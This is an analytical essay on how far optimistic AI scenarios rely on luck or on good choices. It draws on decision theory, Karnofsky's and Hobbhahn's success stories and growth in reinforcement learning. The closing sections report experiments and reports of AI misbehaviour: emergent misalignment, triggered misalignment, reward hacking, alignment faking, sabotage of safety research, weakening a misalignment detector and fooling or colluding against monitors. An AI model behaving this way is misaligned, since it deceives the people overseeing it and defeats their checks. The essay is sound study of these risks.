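# Luck and good decisions in optimistic AI scenarios

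## What counts as a fact and what counts as a choice

Advanced AI here means AI systems that match and then far exceed human ability at most intellectual work. Some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which such systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Researchers and companies have also written success stories, which are step-by-step accounts of how the arrival of advanced AI could go well. In these stories, a good outcome mostly means that no takeover happens, though AI could still do harm in other ways, such as through misuse. The stories depend partly on facts about the world, such as whether a training method works as hoped, and partly on decisions by AI companies and governments.

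### The worry about misaligned AI

Modern AI models learn their behavior from examples; programmers do not write it out line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text or other data. A language model learns to predict the text and picks up a broad stock of information as it does. Developers then refine the model. One of their main tools is reinforcement learning, which strengthens high-scoring behavior and weakens low-scoring behavior. The score may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

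No one installs a goal at either stage. Developers pick the data and the scoring, and the training process adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections inside the model until the scores improve. How the model will behave in situations unlike those in training is a separate question, that of generalization. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score during training, so the researchers could not tell from the score which one the agent had learned.

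An AI system is aligned if it has the aims its developers intend, and misaligned if it does not. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, add that an aligned system must pursue those aims robustly, which the coin agent did not do. Misalignment can come from faulty generalization or from a faulty score. An example of the second is an experiment, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but did not make the answers more correct.

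Worries about loss of control concern AI systems able to plan over long periods, deceive the people who check on them and resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues report deep disagreement about this risk. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The experimental evidence does not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. The studies found some signs of most of these properties, but mainly in artificial settings that may not resemble real use, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues also point out that alignment is sufficient but not necessary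 for control, since good enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. A good outcome is therefore possible even if alignment fails.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it may take years or much less time.

### States and acts

Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, has long separated what a person chooses from what the person cannot control. Savage (1972) gives the classic treatment in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, using the example of an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook's possible acts are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The state of the world is whether the egg is good or rotten. Each act combined with each state gives a consequence. For example, breaking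 a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five, while breaking it into the saucer only leaves a saucer to wash. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes states as "conditions that are out of my control, but matter for what I should do."

The same distinction applies to AI. A favorable fact is something about the world or AI that makes a good outcome more likely and that the actor in question does not decide. A favorable choice is a decision by a developer, a government or anyone else that makes a good outcome more likely.

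States need not involve chance. The egg is good or rotten before the cook touches it, and Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about include yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago and the decimal digits of pi. So a person who says that a good outcome would take luck need not mean that the outcome is random. Whether a training method yields aligned systems may be as settled as the condition of the egg, even if the developers don't know the answer yet.

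Savage also considered a cook who does not know whether one bad egg really spoils a six-egg omelet. He handled this by enlarging the list of states. The egg is either good or bad, and a bad egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four states. The acts stay the same. Uncertainty about how the world will respond to an act is therefore treated as uncertainty about which state is true. Likewise, when a developer chooses to pay for extra safety training, whether the training works counts as a fact and not as part of the choice.

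Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control that make a fair test of the scheme: an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity is mostly a choice, because someone decides whether the system can run code, move money or reach the internet. The propensity that results from a given course of training is a fact, though one that is hard to discern. Capabilities are hard to classify because they depend both on what training can achieve and on how hard developers try to increase them.

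### The same event for different actors

Savage's division between states and acts depends on who is deciding. In another of his examples, a businessman considering buying a property wonders how the next presidential election will go. Millions of voters will decide the election, but the businessman is right to treat the result as a state of the world, because he does not decide it. Savage allowed that the "person" in his theory could also be a family, a corporation or a nation, and the line between states and acts moves with each change of person.

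A treaty that limits AI development is a choice for the governments that sign it. For a researcher who has no influence on those governments, it is a matter of luck, like whether a training method happens to work. Even a government that signs decides only on its own signature and has to hope that the others sign too. The same treaty can therefore be a favorable choice by governments and a favorable fact for the researcher, without contradiction, as long as one says who is acting.

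| | For an AI developer | For a government | For an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a given training method generalizes | Fact nobody chooses | Fact nobody chooses | Fact nobody chooses |
| How much a developer spends on safety | Own choice | Someone else's choice, open to regulation | Someone else's choice |
| Whether governments sign a treaty | Someone else's choice, open to lobbying | Own choice, in part | Someone else's choice |

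In a single decision, other people's choices and facts nobody chooses both count as states. The distinction still matters because argument, money, law or the example of a competitor that slows down first can change what a rival company does, but not how a given training method generalizes. Other people also choose partly based on what they expect everyone else to do, which is why game theory, the study of decisions that depend on one another, developed alongside the theory of individual choice.

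Leaving the actor unnamed leads to two opposite mistakes. If the actor is "humanity", almost everything except the laws of nature becomes a choice, and the problem seems to need only good sense, even though humanity does not make decisions as a single body. If the actor is one private citizen, nearly everything is luck and no effort seems worthwhile, even though bystanders sometimes gain influence later. Two readers of the same success story can agree on every probability in it and still disagree about whether it depends on luck, because one is thinking about what a president could do and the other about what a graduate student could do.

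### Takeoff speed as a mixed variable

Takeoff speed is the leading example of an important factor that is part fact and part choice. A textbook by the AI safety center CeSIA explains why speed matters. Today, when people find a way to persuade a language model to ignore its safeguards, developers can fix the flaw in the next version. A slow takeoff would let people keep finding and fixing flaws this way. In a fast takeoff, a flaw might cause harm before anyone had time to fix it.

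The speed of AI progress depends partly on how AI research works. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes for better AI researchers, and progress accelerates with no additional hardware. Whether such a loop is possible depends on factors such as how quickly new improvements become harder to find, which nobody chooses. Bengio and colleagues mention that progress could be slower because it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Fortune (2026) reported that many experts doubt safety research would speed up along with the rest of AI research, and that OpenAI has admitted it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that is aligned and fully able to improve itself.

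The rest of the speed depends on how fast developers decide to go. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the company expects AI that does AI research to become the factor that determines the pace, but it also wants an international body with the power to slow development down.

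People outside the laboratories also affect the speed of AI progress. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster progress causes more social and economic friction, which then weakens the incentives for further progress. If that is right, the speed depends partly on the choices of a great many people, none of which are made in order to change it.

The speed of a takeoff therefore doesn't show by itself how lucky anyone was. A takeoff could last several years because the research was hard even though every company raced, or because the companies held back even though the research was easy. Savage's omelet example suggests a way to separate the fact from the choice. How fast AI would progress at each level of effort is a fact, and the level of effort is a choice. The same distinction applies to generalization. What each training method would produce is a fact, and which method a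 developer uses is a choice.

A chooser who files a mixed variable under plain facts can make a real error. Savage's businessman finds that he would buy the property if the Republican won and also if the Democrat won, and concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. It is sound for the businessman because his purchase does not affect the election. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer can race or hold back. Racing gives an 80% chance of a good outcome if takeoff is slow and 30% if it is fast, perhaps because it keeps the developer ahead of careless rivals. Holding back gives 75% and 25%. Racing looks better by five points either way. But racing also makes a fast takeoff likelier. If takeoff stays slow with probability 20% when the developer races and 80% when it holds back, the overall chances are

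- racing: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40%
- holding back: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%

and the ranking turns over. The standard rule, as Thoma states it, weights the value of each outcome by the probability of the state and adds up the results. In the sum above, the probability of the state changes with the act. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, presents the later theory of Richard Jeffrey as an improvement on Savage's because it covers acts and states that depend on each other in this way.

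### How much of a success is luck

Suppose we have sorted the facts from the choices, and the relevant facts are either all good or all bad, and the relevant choices either all good or all poor. Even then, the question "how much of the success was luck?" usually has no definite answer. The following example shows why, again using invented numbers for the chance of a good outcome in each of the four cases.

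| | Good choices | Poor choices |
|---|---|---|
| Good facts | 95% | 60% |
| Bad facts | 30% | 2% |

The chance rises 93 points, from 2% in the worst case to 95% in the best. How much of that rise is due to facts and how much to choices depends only on which changes first. If the facts change first, good facts raise the chance from 2% to 60%, which is 58 points, and good choices add the remaining 35. If the choices change first, good choices raise the chance from 2% to 30%, which is 28 points, and good facts add the remaining 65.

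The discrepancy is 7 points in both cases because good facts and good choices interact. Starting from the worst case, good facts alone add 58 points to the chance of success and good choices alone add 28, for a total of 86, but the two together add 93. The other 7 points appear only when both are present, as might happen if careful testing helps most with a training method that basically works. If the factors are added one at a time, whichever comes second gets credit for those 7 points. Working backward from success counts them twice. Removing the good facts lowers the chance by 65 points and removing the good choices lowers it by 35, which assigns 100 points of credit for a 93-point increase.

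Averaging the two orders gives 61.5 points to facts and 31.5 to choices. Game theorists call this procedure the Shapley value, and it is a fair way to split a joint product when somebody has to be paid. Here it divides the 7 points equally between facts and choices, which doesn't reveal a true share for either.

With these numbers the ambiguity is small, and "about two-thirds luck" would not be very misleading. With other numbers, the split depends entirely on which factor is counted first. If success required both good facts and good choices, the factor counted first would get no credit and the second would get all of it. If either were enough alone, the first would get all the credit. An optimist who thinks alignment will prove easy and an optimist who trusts governments to be careful may therefore be describing the same table but counting the factors in a different order.

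The split between luck and choice also depends on whose point of view is taken. For an onlooker who influences none of the choices in the table, all 93 points are luck. If the table separated one's own choices from other people's, it would have three factors and six possible orders of counting.

A developer deciding whether to take care does not need the division. It needs to know how much good choices would add, which the table shows is 35 points if the facts are good and 28 if they are bad. If good and bad facts are equally likely, the expected gain is 31.5 points. This equals the averaged share because averaging the two orders gives the two states equal weight. If the developer were 90% sure of good facts, the expected gain would be 34.3 points.

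## Success by luck, as described in 2022 and 2023

Two texts from 2022 and 2023 explicitly included luck in their accounts of how the future of AI could go well. Marius Hobbhahn and four co-authors sketched six scenarios in *What success looks like* (2022). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* (March 2023) that people might avoid an AI takeover even if they handled the problem badly. Neither text is strictly a forecast. Hobbhahn and colleagues admitted that their scenarios often left out important counterarguments, and Karnofsky called part of his essay hand-wavy. But both texts state their lucky assumptions openly, and enough time has passed to check one of those assumptions.

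### Six scenarios from 2022

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote about the arrival of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The table sorts their scenarios by the facts and choices each one requires.

| Scenario | Favorable facts | Favorable choices | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is much easier than expected | Better models understand human values better and do not seek influence | Few beyond ordinary research and repair | Not likely |
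| Many technical and governance measures work together | Safeguards improve faster than AI systems learn to fool them | Companies test heavily, and governments reward safety | More plausible than easy alignment |
| Accident and regulation | An accident alarms the world but leaves it able to respond | Governments restrict AI, and researchers use the extra time | Somewhat unlikely, but likelier than the two above |
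| Alignment by chance | The first powerful system happens to be safe, and safety costs little | Its operators use it to make later systems safe | Unlikely |
| Cooperation led by the US and China | Visible failures convince both countries of the danger | The great powers restrict development and monitor one another | Works only if all relevant powers are highly willing |
| A national "Apollo Project" | Powerful AI needs more computing power than companies can afford | A leading state spends its head start on safety | A large enough head start is somewhat unlikely |

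Easy alignment comes closest to pure luck, but only if success means no more than avoiding a takeover. A commenter asked what would happen if bad people built the first aligned systems, or well-meaning people who had no idea what to do with them. The authors accepted the criticism as fair.

The scenario with many measures also depends on a favorable fact, even though companies and governments work hard throughout. Models sometimes fool several tests, but another check always catches them, which requires that the checks not all fail together. Suppose a company runs five checks, each of which misses one deceptive model in five. If the failures are unrelated, all five checks miss about one deceptive model in 3,000, but if a model that can fool one check can fool them all, they miss one in five. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves worried that several AI systems might cooperate to fool the safeguards.

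In the accident scenario, the lucky event is a stock market crash, which an AI system at a financial firm causes by exploiting a loophole. The resulting recession destroys hundreds of millions of jobs. Governments respond with strict rules, as they did after accidents at nuclear power plants, and alignment researchers gain time, money and recruits. A commenter doubted that governments would respond this way, because they might just blame the country responsible and fix the particular weakness, or regulate how people use AI while companies went on building larger models. In either case, nobody would have made good use of the accident.

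### Easy alignment and alignment by chance

Two of the scenarios involve different kinds of luck about alignment itself. In the easy-alignment scenario, the luck is in how training works in general. Hobbhahn and colleagues compare AI systems with parents, who mostly protect their children, with governments, which elections keep roughly in line with voters, and with companies, which profits keep roughly in line with customers. These mechanisms are fairly simple, and perhaps a simple mechanism will also work for AI. Hobbhahn and colleagues did not find the comparison strong, because markets can fail occasionally without great harm, whereas a single misaligned AI could be disastrous.

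In the scenario of alignment by chance, alignment remains a hard problem and safety researchers have made no breakthrough. The first powerful system nevertheless happens to infer its operators' intentions fairly well and mostly considers plans they would endorse. The luck applies only to that system, and nobody has a method for repeating the result.

Suppose the world will build ten powerful systems. Luck about how training works applies to all of them, so if there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, there is a 50% chance that all ten are aligned. If each system instead has its own separate 50% chance, the chance that all ten are aligned is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%.

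Real cases would probably fall in between. Developers train successive systems in similar ways, often starting from the same pretrained model, so if one system is safe, the next is more likely to be safe. But even if alignment is easy for roughly human-level AI, the same methods could fail on far more capable AI.

A developer with one safe system may not know whether alignment is easy or the system was a fluke. Suppose the developer gave easy alignment a 5% chance before training, and thought that if alignment was hard, a given system would still turn out safe 10% of the time. Easy alignment then produces a safe first system in 5% of all cases, and luck produces one in 9.5%. The developer should therefore put about 34% on easy alignment and only about 41% on the next system being safe. These figures assume that the developer can tell a safe system from one that merely behaves well under observation,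 which would be difficult if safety research had produced nothing useful.

Alignment by chance is therefore only the first step to success, and good decisions must follow before a later system turns out unaligned. In the scenario, safety researchers persuade the operators to use their lucky system to invent a reliable way of aligning later ones. Governments and companies then cooperate to enforce its use. It helps that the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, is very small, so most developers adopt the method voluntarily. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the scenario unlikely because it needs both luck and a strategy that prevents every deployment of unaligned AI.

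### Karnofsky's luck story

Karnofsky had already written two success stories, one with a relatively gradual takeoff and one with a more sudden one. Both required many good choices by a leading AI company and by an organization that sets safety standards and monitors compliance. *Success without dignity* drops that requirement. The title is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who had used "dignity" to mean how well humanity tries to survive. Karnofsky imagined a future with very little dignity, in which the groups working on catastrophic risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and nobody makes a highly surprising discovery. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%.

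He did not calculate this figure, and he meant it as a reason to work harder, since a 10% chance of survival is hardly comforting. In the story, someone must first build safe AI that is roughly as capable as humans, and the world must then keep anyone from deploying dangerous systems. A one-in-three chance at each stage would give 11% overall, so exceeding 10% takes only moderate optimism about each stage.

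Little effort by safety researchers does not mean that nobody chooses well. Karnofsky expected companies to invest in better supervision of their models for commercial reasons, and to search hard for faults because they fear lawsuits. For an outside safety researcher, these decisions still count as luck. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, and has said that this may affect his views.)

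### Four questions about training

Whether ordinary training produces a dangerous system depends, in Karnofsky's account, on four things that are hard to predict.

He asks how accurate the reinforcement is. If a model can get a better score by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors, training may teach it to do so. This factor depends on both decisions and luck. Developers choose how much to spend on supervision, such as splitting tasks into parts that people can check or having AI systems criticize each other's work, but how well a given kind of supervision resists deception is outside their control.

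Success may also depend on how natural the intended generalization is. A model with high scores might have learned to do what its supervisor hopes for, or to do whatever earns reward. Which it learned is an empirical question that later experiments have begun to examine. Karnofsky saw a reason for hope in pretraining, which may give models a rich set of human concepts, including doing what somebody wants. Pretraining would also supply the concept of fooling somebody, but fooling people might be too difficult for a roughly human-level system under even basic audits. A little reinforcement learning could then be enough to get the model to generalize as intended. One commenter objected that a sufficiently advanced agent would have several hypotheses about what brings it reward, and might test an unintended one whenever it had little to lose, even if it found the intended one more plausible.

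Developers can also choose whether to reward results or steps. In outcome-based training, a model takes many unsupervised steps and people judge only the final result, so they could easily reward hidden deception by mistake. In process-based training, people approve each step. That could still teach a model to do what people think they want instead of what they really want, but Karnofsky considered this noticeably less dangerous. Developers are under pressure to train on outcomes because it looks more powerful, and they don't control how much more powerful it is.

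Last, Karnofsky asked whether a capable AI naturally or even necessarily forms ambitious goals. The answer is a fact about how capable systems work, although developers may affect the result for a particular system through its training. He thought the question was unsettled and noted that current methods are not clearly designed to produce systems that pursue one goal to the extreme. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held the opposing view. Karnofsky could imagine being about 70% confident in Soares's view after a lot more thinking, but he doubted that most people were in a position to be so sure.

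On these questions, Karnofsky found the models of early 2023 fairly reassuring. They had "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", which favored human-like concepts and left few chances to gain from deceiving a supervisor. He could imagine such models becoming transformative with a few additions, such as better memory and the ability to delegate work to copies of themselves. He guessed that more training on outcomes would make the situation worse, but he was not certain.

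He also described countermeasures whose success would depend on luck rather than new insight. Developers might train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, with people checking a random sample of the arguments in depth. They might present a model with fake opportunities to misbehave and train the bad behavior away, or train it on its own internal states to discourage dishonesty. Developers can choose whether to use these measures. But training on internal states could also teach a model to disguise them, and developers can't choose whether a roughly human-level system would be capable of that.

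### After the first safe systems

Safe, roughly human-level AI would not end the danger, because other people could still build something more dangerous. Developers might also use the safe systems to create more advanced ones to which the old countermeasures no longer apply. Karnofsky hopes the safe systems would do a huge amount of alignment research, threat assessment and monitoring. They would also work on making AI more capable, but safety research would not have to keep pace with capabilities forever, since a single decisive result could be enough.

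He gave three examples. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, and developers might adopt it widely. Someone might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments enforce strict standards. Or AI might become so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. Whether a cheap method exists is a matter of fact, and so is the balance between attack and defense in computer security. Success through a demonstration depends much more on choices, because governments have to act on what they see.

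Any of these could lead to a world in which aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Humans and aligned AI could then use their greater numbers to enforce standards that keep misaligned systems rare. Karnofsky conceded that a small minority of misaligned systems might still cause a catastrophe, but thought optimism was the right default in such a world.

Karnofsky discussed three main objections to this picture. First, AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors so quickly that no safe human-level systems are around to help. Second, it might be very hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious, misaligned aims. Third, attack might be so much easier than defense that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He considered each objection plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. He accepted that far more capable AI could follow human-level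 AI within months, but replied that large numbers of AI workers might get a lot done in that time.

Three objections can leave poor odds of avoiding a takeover even if each is less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose each has a 49% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%. If they are either all right or all wrong, it is 51%. If they tend to be right in different circumstances, it could be zero. These are not chances of survival, because a correct objection would not guarantee a takeover. But Karnofsky's figures don't determine whether takeover is the most likely result.

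### The burden of proof

Karnofsky thought that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, and that the burden of proof lies with those who deny it. He questioned why anyone should be certain of an AI takeover, since it is a fairly specific event and the assumption of minimal effort leaves most of the future open.

This works as an argument against certainty, but it does much less to support a figure of 10%, or any other figure. Whether an outcome looks specific depends on how one describes it. "AI systems take control" is a specific event, but so is "humans keep control of systems far more capable than themselves", and a pessimist could ask why anyone should expect the second by default.

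One commenter agreed that the burden of proof lay with the pessimists but thought the default was weaker than Karnofsky did. The commenter wrote that people who introduce a revolutionary technology have almost never shown much foresight about its long-term effects. Social media companies made few efforts to prevent harm to society, and the food industry did little about obesity. Talk of avoiding a catastrophe by luck suggests that everything would be fine if nothing unusual happened, but the commenter thought that humanity had never really controlled technology and would need an unusual improvement for things to go well.

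The examples support the claim that companies will be careless, but they give much less support to a forecast of takeover, because societies survived all of these harms and could respond to them afterward. Karnofsky had already granted the carelessness. He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire", but he thought most successful human projects look that way from close up, including the eradication of smallpox. A flawed measure can still work, just as a bed net with large holes may still prevent malaria. The disagreement is over whether people will be able to repair the damage from AI after they see it, as they usually have with past harms. That depends on takeoff speed and on how well misaligned systems can hide, and history is little guide to either. The commenter likewise concluded that arguments about such specifics should count for far more than starting assumptions.

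For Karnofsky, the default mattered mainly because it affects what people do. He pictured the chance of success rising along an S-shaped curve as conditions improve, slowly at first, then steeply, before leveling off. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the gain from a small improvement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of success. This is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.09 when p is 10%. The same modest safety work would therefore add about nine times as much to the chance of success if Karnofsky was right about the 10% as it would if the true figure was 1%.

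### Safe actors and cautious actors

Karnofsky had previously hoped that "cautious actors" would join forces and hold back the incautious ones. Later in 2023, in an essay proposing a "playbook" of useful measures, he wrote instead of "safe actors", to include developers who are safe mostly because they are lucky or because alignment takes few resources.

An AI system's safety depends on more than its developer's caution. A careful company can test its models at length and still deploy a misaligned one if its tests cannot detect the problem. If the usual training happens to work, even a careless company can deploy an aligned model, and that model counts as much toward outnumbering misaligned AI as one that a careful company worked hard to make safe.

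The distinction matters more over a longer period. Careless developers may remain safe if alignment is easy in general, but if their first system was safe by chance, they have no reason to expect the next one to be safe, and they may not have built the tests that would reveal a problem. Outsiders would have trouble telling which developers to trust, since a year without serious incidents looks much the same whether it came from skill or luck. Such a year could even make careful companies seem to have wasted their money.

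### How reinforcement learning grew

Karnofsky's observation about training was sound when he made it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then began to train pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The first well-known result was OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers.

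The increase was fast. OpenAI trained o3, released four months after o1, with ten times as much computing power as o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the tenfold figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were quickly working up to hundreds of millions and billions. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described this spending as generally small compared with spending on pretraining. A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI presented a chart for its Grok 4 model in which the two were about equal.

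Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute, so the available figures cover only a few models and do not all measure the same thing. One of the more recent figures comes from *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which is about a coding model that Cursor built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Share of training compute | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
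| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 17% | Reinforcement learning, as estimated by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 50% | Reinforcement learning, from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 9% | All training after pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% | Reinforcement learning and other additional training by Cursor |

These numbers do not form a smooth trend, and Cursor's 85% would be lower if it covered reinforcement learning alone. But even the smallest is well above the "tiny amounts" of early 2023. Other evidence also suggests an increase. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months got its improvements only from later training. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which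 supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

Developers had good commercial reasons for the change. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. This timing is consistent with reasoning models having caused the speedup, but does not prove it.

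So the condition that Karnofsky found reassuring depended partly on luck and partly on companies' choices. Nobody chose how much capability a little reinforcement learning would add, but a handful of companies chose to use it, and within about two years they had removed much of what made the shortest path to powerful AI look safe. Karnofsky had guessed that this would happen, so it does not refute him. It does show how quickly a favorable condition can disappear when it depends on people who have a strong incentive to change their choices.

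The change makes the answers to two of his four questions look less favorable. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on long coding tasks that can take hundreds of actions, and it is hard for people to approve every one. Scoring tasks accurately also gets harder as their number grows. Anthropic says it has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which its models misbehaved, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

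The share of compute is a crude measure of the danger, however. A long task may end in a single score, so a model learns far less from each unit of compute in reinforcement learning than from predicting text. The human concepts from pretraining, on which Karnofsky placed much of his hope, may well survive. Reinforcement learning is also part of how developers teach good behavior. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to be helpful, honest and harmless, as well as to write code and solve scientific problems. Safety depends on which behavior the training rewards, and the share of compute doesn't measure that.

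Future choices, including ones made for safety, could shift the balance further. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared limits but warns that this one would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 reports that he considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage for misalignment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favor the limit on balance, but they think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That would be nearly the reverse of the path Karnofsky found reassuring, in which AI's abilities came almost entirely from pretraining.

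Hobbhahn, the first author of the 2022 scenarios, now heads Apollo Research, which studies what reinforcement learning does to models. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that developers can find and change those that favor misaligned traits.

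## Experiments on whether good behavior generalizes

Karnofsky had few experiments to go on when he asked which generalizations come naturally to a model. Researchers have since run many, in which they train a model on one narrow kind of behavior and observe what it does in other situations. Some results are alarming and others encouraging, and the difference often depends on training details that look minor.

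### Two older arguments

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that the capabilities of AI systems would generalize further than their alignment. False beliefs or bad plans make a system fail at its tasks in every field, so training keeps pushing it toward general competence. But a competent system can have slightly wrong aims without failing at anything, so nothing corrects them. Soares compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and the resulting intelligence also worked for mathematics and spaceflight. But people did not come to aim at having as many descendants as possible, and they used contraception once they had it.

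Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the reverse was more likely. Judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it. For example, people who cannot cook can still tell a good meal from a bad one. Human writing is full of such judgments, so a model can learn from pretraining what people value, long before it can act competently in the world. This argument is stronger as a claim about what models know than about what they aim at, because a model could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Neither argument is enough to predict what a particular course of training will do.

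### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in 2025. They fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further on a small set of examples). In the examples, an assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security holes, which the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting models wrote insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

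Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the users in the examples wanted it for educational purposes. So the security holes mattered less than what they implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' software is probably malicious, and malicious characters in human writing tend to be bad in many ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses one interpretation, that the training gives the model a broadly misaligned character.

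This is bad news for optimists because a narrow fault in training spread far beyond its subject. It also gives them some hope, because the fault spread in a pattern people can recognize. That suggests models use the human concepts Karnofsky based his hopes on, and good behavior might spread in the same way.

Real training data would contain a few bad examples among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

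| Insecure code in the training mix | Form of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Normal | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Answer in Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Normal | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 90% | Answer in Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models had learned to misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad examples, so a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have thought that the good examples had cured the problem. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training mix. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

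Training the models on good examples afterward did not fully work either. After 10,000 such examples, models could pass the normal questions and still fail the ones that hinted at code. The reassuring result about educational code was also incomplete, because GPT-4.1 became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies did reduce misbehavior even when the cue was present. But the experiments show that a developer could easily mistake a gap in the tests for good luck.

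### Cheating on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues wrote the bad examples themselves, but a model can also discover bad behavior during reinforcement learning. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks after receiving hints about how to cheat.

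The cheating models also began pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals, as Jose and Stastny (2026) summarize in *Shallow Beliefs*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. After Anthropic tried to correct the problem by training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned when programming.

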